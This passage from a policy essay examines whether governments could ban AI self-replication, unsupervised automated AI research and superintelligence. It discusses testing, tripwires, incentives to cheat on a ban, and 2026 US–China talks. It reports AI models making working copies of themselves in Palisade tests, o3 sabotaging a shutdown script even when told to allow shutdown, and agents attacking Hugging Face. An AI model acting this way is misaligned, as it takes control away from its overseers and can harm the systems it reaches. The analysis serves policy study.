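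**Automated AI research** looks like the hardest of the three to inspect. Supervised and unsupervised research use the same chips and produce the same kind of code, and the difference may be whether an employee read the results before the next experiment began. A law could require a person to sign for each training run, but a company could comply by having someone approve hundreds of runs a day without reviewing them. To check whether the supervision was real, an inspector would have to watch the research, which is an AI company's most valuable secret.

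Nobody uses **superintelligence** yet, so its overlap with ordinary computing is in the data centres that would build it, which also serve ordinary customers. For now, the forbidden training differs from their other work in its size. This gives superintelligence the best prospects for inspection of the three, as long as training still needs large numbers of chips.

### Tests, intentions and tripwires

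Several designs try to act before a capability is in use without outlawing everything that might lead to it.

One is a duty to test. Under the Beijing statement, developers would have to show through experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems will not cross a red line. A bill before the US Senate since September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would make federal testing compulsory for the largest models. CongressDocket gives the bill's threshold as 10²⁶ operations, five times GPT-4's scale, so it would exempt many models that the Sanders and Casar pause would cover. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* puts the minimum fine at $1 million for each day of violation. For a company earning $70 billion a year, that is about 0.5% of a day's revenue, so the minimum alone would hardly deter it.

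Testing interferes little with customers and lets governments learn what models can do. But tests are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, because the examiner may have given poor instructions, or the model may perform better with tools that appear a month later.

Under Sanders and Casar's early summary, the new agency would go beyond testing and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. Removal is feasible when an ability depends on specialised knowledge that developers can leave out of the training data. It is much less promising for self-replication, because developers can't remove a model's skill at installing software without ruining it as a programming assistant. In practice, they train the model to refuse to copy itself. Refusals are unreliable, though. In Palisade's tests, GPT-5.4 refused more than half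 the time but still made working copies on some of its other attempts.

A ban could cover only intentional development, just as the blinding-laser protocol covers only weapons "specifically designed" to blind. Governments could forbid anyone to train a model to copy itself without approval, or to reward it for copying itself during training. Few honest companies would object. But self-replication seems to emerge as a by-product of models getting better at programming, and a ban on intent would not cover that. Such a ban suits superintelligence better, since some companies have announced that they are building it, though they could easily evade the ban by keeping that aim private.

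Recklessness, the standard the Act applies to individuals in certain cases, is a useful middle course. It covers anyone who knew of a serious risk and carried on, whatever they were trying to achieve. It would also work well with compulsory testing, because an executive who released a model's weights after reading a report that the model could copy itself could not easily claim to have been unaware of the risk.

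The most promising design may be a tripwire, a measurable event that all parties agree in advance will trigger a pause. Commercial work continues until then, and governments don't have to decide what counts as a crisis after one has begun. Companies have written tripwires for themselves. The *Global Call* quotes an OpenAI rule to "halt further development" of models above a critical level of hacking ability until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

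Self-replication shows the risk of letting companies set their own limits. Anthropic and OpenAI both had rules that called for stricter treatment of models with this ability, and both loosened them as their models improved. Under an agreement between governments, a government would at least need the other parties' consent to loosen the rules. The Call suggests an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would write standard tests and check compliance independently.

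A tripwire also has to be set far enough below the dangerous level, because capabilities can jump from one model to the next. Suppose governments had agreed in 2025 to act once a model produced working copies in half of its attempts in a test like Palisade's. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, succeeded in 16 per cent of attempts when it did not refuse. Three months later, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent. Inspectors who tested only finished models would have seen one well below the line and the next far above it. They would have needed to test Opus 4.6 during its training, with the power to stop it, or to set the line low enough that Opus 4.5 had already crossed it.

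## Whether governments would still agree to a ban

A tripwire works only if governments agree to it, and they may not want to even if there is still time. Talks on autonomous weapons began years before armies bought the weapons in bulk, but stalled mainly because a few powerful states did not want a treaty. Nobody has built superintelligence, so a ban on it could still come early, but that doesn't mean the United States and China would accept one.

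### The shared-interest argument

In his RUSI commentary, Browne argues that all governments should in principle be able to agree to prohibit superintelligence. His reasoning has four steps:

1. Nobody could control a superintelligence.
2. An uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten every state, including the one that built it.
3. So no state gains if anyone builds one.
4. So every state has a reason to join a ban.

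Browne supports the first step with warnings from leading AI scientists and a comparison with the first nuclear test. Before that test in 1945, some physicists feared the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extremely unlikely and went ahead. Browne says today's scientists can't offer that kind of reassurance, because they see no technical way to control a system more intelligent than people. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that control will fail. Someone may find a method before anyone builds such a system, and each government will make its own guess about how likely that is.

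If the first step is right, the second and third are hard to dispute, since a country whose own laboratory lost control of its AI would be in as much danger as its rivals. The last step is less certain, because a government may fear superintelligence and still refuse to sign if it expects its rival to build one anyway.

Dodge and Hochberg argue that China favours international limits on AI for two reasons. They think it intends to cheat while American law holds American companies to the rules, and that it would gain from slowing everyone else down because it is behind in leading models and chips. Their evidence includes trade agreements that they say China evaded, German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of arms treaties. They also point out that in 2025, the same year China proposed a world body for AI cooperation, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's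 Claude to try to spy on about thirty organisations and broke into roughly four. The spying broke no AI treaty, but it makes Chinese promises harder to trust.

A halt would give the trailing country an advantage only if it cheated, because the American lead would remain if both countries complied. And cheating would be worthwhile only for a government that expected to control the AI it built in secret.

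Dodge and Hochberg give a reason to doubt that control will be easy. They cite a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and still got around it in 7 of 100 when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. They conclude that controlling the spread of such systems is "incredibly important", yet they want the United States to develop AI as quickly as possible. According to their footnote, Claude wrote most of the section containing this passage and they edited it, which may explain why the passage fits poorly with the rest.

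A rough calculation shows how much a government's interest in a ban depends on the chance of losing control. Suppose, arbitrarily, that a government values building a controllable superintelligence first at +1, its rival doing so at −1, a disaster in which nobody has control at −9, and a ban that both countries keep at 0. The table gives the average result for a country that secretly builds a superintelligence while its rival keeps the ban, and for two countries that race without a ban, one with a 90% chance of finishing first and the other with 10%.

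| Chance of losing control | Cheating on a ban | Racing as the favourite | Racing as the underdog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |
| 5% | +0.5 | +0.3 | −1.2 |
| 10% | 0 | −0.2 | −1.6 |
| 30% | −2.0 | −2.1 | −3.3 |

If the risk of disaster is 1%, the table supports Dodge and Hochberg, because a country gains by cheating and the leader does better by racing than by accepting a ban. If the risk is 30%, it supports Browne, because a ban is better for both countries and neither would want to cheat. The leader starts to prefer a ban at about 8%, and countries stop gaining from cheating at 10%. A government that considered the disaster 99 times as bad as a rival's victory would have no reason to cheat if the risk were above 1%.

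The US and Chinese governments may estimate the risk differently. If Washington put it at 30% and Beijing at 1%, Washington would want a ban but would have good reason to expect Beijing to break it. Evidence about whether AI can be controlled, if both governments trusted it, could therefore help a treaty more than alarm in only one of them.

Self-replication without approval is a simpler case, because it offers a government little to win, except perhaps in cyber operations.

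### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. During Trump's state visit to Beijing in May, they discussed guardrails for AI but signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). Days later, China confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on the subject (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026).

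Specialists disagreed about how much the visit had achieved. An assessment from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. The sociologist Junmin Wang, writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, thought the summit had achieved almost nothing on science and technology.

The first official American text is a White House fact sheet from Xi's visit to Washington in September, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its main terms. The two countries set up a dialogue on "Super Intelligence (SI)", the Trump administration's name for AI in general, to "exchange views on risks and benefits". They also agreed to open a channel for communicating about incidents.

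China's one-page statement also mentioned the incident channel and a dialogue in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Neither government explained when it would use the channel. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it for or what each side would tell the other.

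Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings, but said the two countries should have "no illusions" about their differences.

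Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". The American state broadcaster VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. But Trump and Xi did put another principle in writing in Shenzhen, where they issued a joint declaration with Putin that nobody can win a nuclear war, according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

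Bessent's own wording also varied. The Straits Times reports in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* that he said in the same interview that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no major operation should begin without a human being involved. Requiring a person to take part in every military decision would prevent a drone from choosing its own target. But if a person only has to approve a major operation, a general could order an attack and leave thousands of drones to choose targets for themselves, which would allow much of what the Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command is for. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

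None of these arrangements limits an AI capability. An American company could train a superintelligence, or a Chinese one could release a model that copies itself, without either government breaking its commitments. The dialogue may still be useful groundwork, because two countries can't agree on a tripwire unless they accept the same tests, and a government that detected agents spreading abroad would need someone to contact there.

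### What each government thinks of slowing down

Trump has rejected a general slowdown several times. When Amodei called for one in September, Trump described such efforts as a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). After the September summit, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and led China by at least a year. In Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, as VOA reports.

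Trump sounded more willing to accept limits after the Shenzhen summit. At the White House on 20 November, he told reporters that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), though he gave no details. In *Bessent*, Frudd (2026) quotes him as saying he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

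That remark supports the critics who say that commercial investment has made a ban harder, because the president gave the money at stake as a reason to limit regulation. He didn't distinguish between the value of current products and value that depends on superintelligence. A ban that protected current products would address part of this objection, but not his other one, that "whoever wins SI wins", since a government that believes this will want to build the most capable system first.

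The US government is more willing to restrict AI when the target is China. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened limits on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent remotely. The department has also restricted an American company for security reasons. In June, according to Dodge and Hochberg, it told Anthropic to treat its newest models as subject to export controls, and Anthropic withdrew its Mythos and Fable models from public release. Anthropic had a newer Fable model on the market by September. The episode suggests that the government will interrupt a company's business if it sees a threat from foreign users, but accepting a permanent limit on American laboratories would be a bigger step.

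The Trump administration has mostly relied on promises from American AI companies. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor might discover a dangerous capability that a company had missed or hidden, but these terms would not stop the company from developing it further.

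China supports international rules for AI in principle. Xi has called for a global framework, and Chinese officials say countries should work together. But the Foreign Ministry reacted angrily to Amodei's essay. According to The Korea Times, ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

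Those responses are weak evidence that China would refuse to slow down. Amodei had called for a slower pace while also demanding that the United States keep denying China advanced chips, and the Chinese complaints were mainly about containment. An offer that applied equally to both countries might get a different answer, but neither government has made one in public so far.

China may also want superintelligence less than some American companies do. The Chinese scholar Di, in *China’s AI Strategy*, contrasts an American quest for machines that surpass people with a Chinese preference for specialised systems that bring practical returns. If he is right, China would give up less than the United States under a ban on superintelligence. However, he does not speak for the government, and he also wants China to use subsidies and diplomacy to spread its AI abroad. Rebecca Arcesati, a China analyst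 who introduces the English version of his essay, thinks Xi has his own "messianic" faith in AI as a solution to the country's problems.

### The end-of-2026 deadline

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. By early December they had not reached one, and they couldn't realistically negotiate one in the remaining weeks.

The organisers had also described a more modest route. By the end of the year, the UN General Assembly could welcome a set of red lines and invite negotiations, or a group of willing countries could issue a joint ministerial statement to start treaty talks. Even this looked unlikely, because in November Guterres was still asking governments to begin discussing how to manage AI risks. Trump and Xi were expected to meet for a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit in Miami, but their earlier meetings give little reason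 to expect a treaty.

The campaign has made some progress. Its organisers say they have worked with diplomats from more than twenty countries and held six workshops in six months. They say participants kept returning to the same six areas of risk, including loss of control and offensive cyber capabilities. But it is much easier to agree on which dangers matter than on what to prohibit, and the countries the organisers name as workshop participants don't include the United States or China.

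Governments could still agree to a ban after missing the deadline, since nothing about superintelligence changes on 1 January 2027. But missing it is evidence that they are moving slowly while the companies move quickly.

### Whether a closed window can reopen

After a scare, governments sometimes accept a limit they had refused for years. The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in 1958, when both already had large arsenals. They were still deadlocked when the Cuban Missile Crisis brought them close to war in October 1962. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline, and that August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The crisis made both leaders keener to reduce the danger, though it was not the only cause of the treaty.

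The treaty also allowed both countries to keep testing underground and building weapons, which they did for decades. So a crisis can help governments agree to a late ban, but they may still exempt the activity they value most.

Some people have compared the new US–China incident channel to the Cold War hotline, which was set up after the Cuban missile crisis. The incidents of 2026 have been far less frightening than that crisis, but they seem to have changed what officials talk about. In September, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Bessent put "uncontrollable agents" first in a list of dangers to discuss with China, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. The incidents can't have caused the dialogue, since Beijing had confirmed it in May.

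American politicians have also asked for stronger measures. Sanders and Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence in September. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer at Meta, published an essay saying that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. According to VOA, Representative Yassamin Ansari reposted the essay and urged Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, adding that this "can't wait until 2027". Wang did not call for a ban, but his doubts are notable because Meta says it wants to build superintelligence.

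Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, to preserve human judgement and skills as the military adopts AI. Frudd reports that Congress has passed neither.

Polls found support for caution even before these incidents. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, surveyed 3,128 American adults. They asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. The question did not mention a ban, and many people will accept safety rules without wanting to prohibit anything.

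The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, asked 2,000 American adults a more relevant question in autumn 2025. 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. That figure includes people who want only a delay, and few of those surveyed had probably thought much about the subject before. Both surveys took place before the Hugging Face attack, so they can't show whether it changed anyone's mind.

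Voters showed more concrete opposition to the industry's expansion in the November midterm elections, when people from both parties opposed the unrestricted growth of data centres, according to KJZZ. But communities have complained mainly about noise and environmental damage, and people with those complaints may not object to superintelligence if it is built in another state. Their opposition could slow the construction that superintelligence would need, but it is a poor substitute for support for a treaty.

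There are good reasons to think that alarm won't last. Britain held the first AI safety summit in 2023, soon after warnings of human extinction had reached a wide audience. At the follow-up summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance told the delegates, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and said he had come to talk about AI opportunity. Companies had built much more capable models in the less than two years between the summits.

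Alarm can also lead to rules that burden nobody very much. When Bessent discussed the Hugging Face attack, he said OpenAI's management was responsible and that AI laboratories "can slow down anytime they want to". Holding companies liable for their agents might make them more careful, but it would still let them decide how fast to develop AI. Eight days later the administration published a voluntary accord. If politicians can point to a signing ceremony after an incident, they may feel less pressure to pass a law.

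An incident can even strengthen the case for developing AI faster. In November Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and blamed them for AI-based attacks. He said the best defence was for American laboratories to "continue at the frontier", as Frudd reports. A Chinese official could use the same argument about OpenAI's agents. An attack would help a ban only if each government saw the danger in AI itself and not only in the other country's AI.

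Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, told VOA that deadly mistakes by military AI will happen repeatedly "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He wants governments to prepare before that happens. For self-replication, the warning could plausibly be a serious but limited outbreak, in which copies of a model spread through several countries and took months to remove. Governments would still be able to act afterwards. For superintelligence, the first unmistakable failure might be the loss of control that the ban was supposed to prevent.
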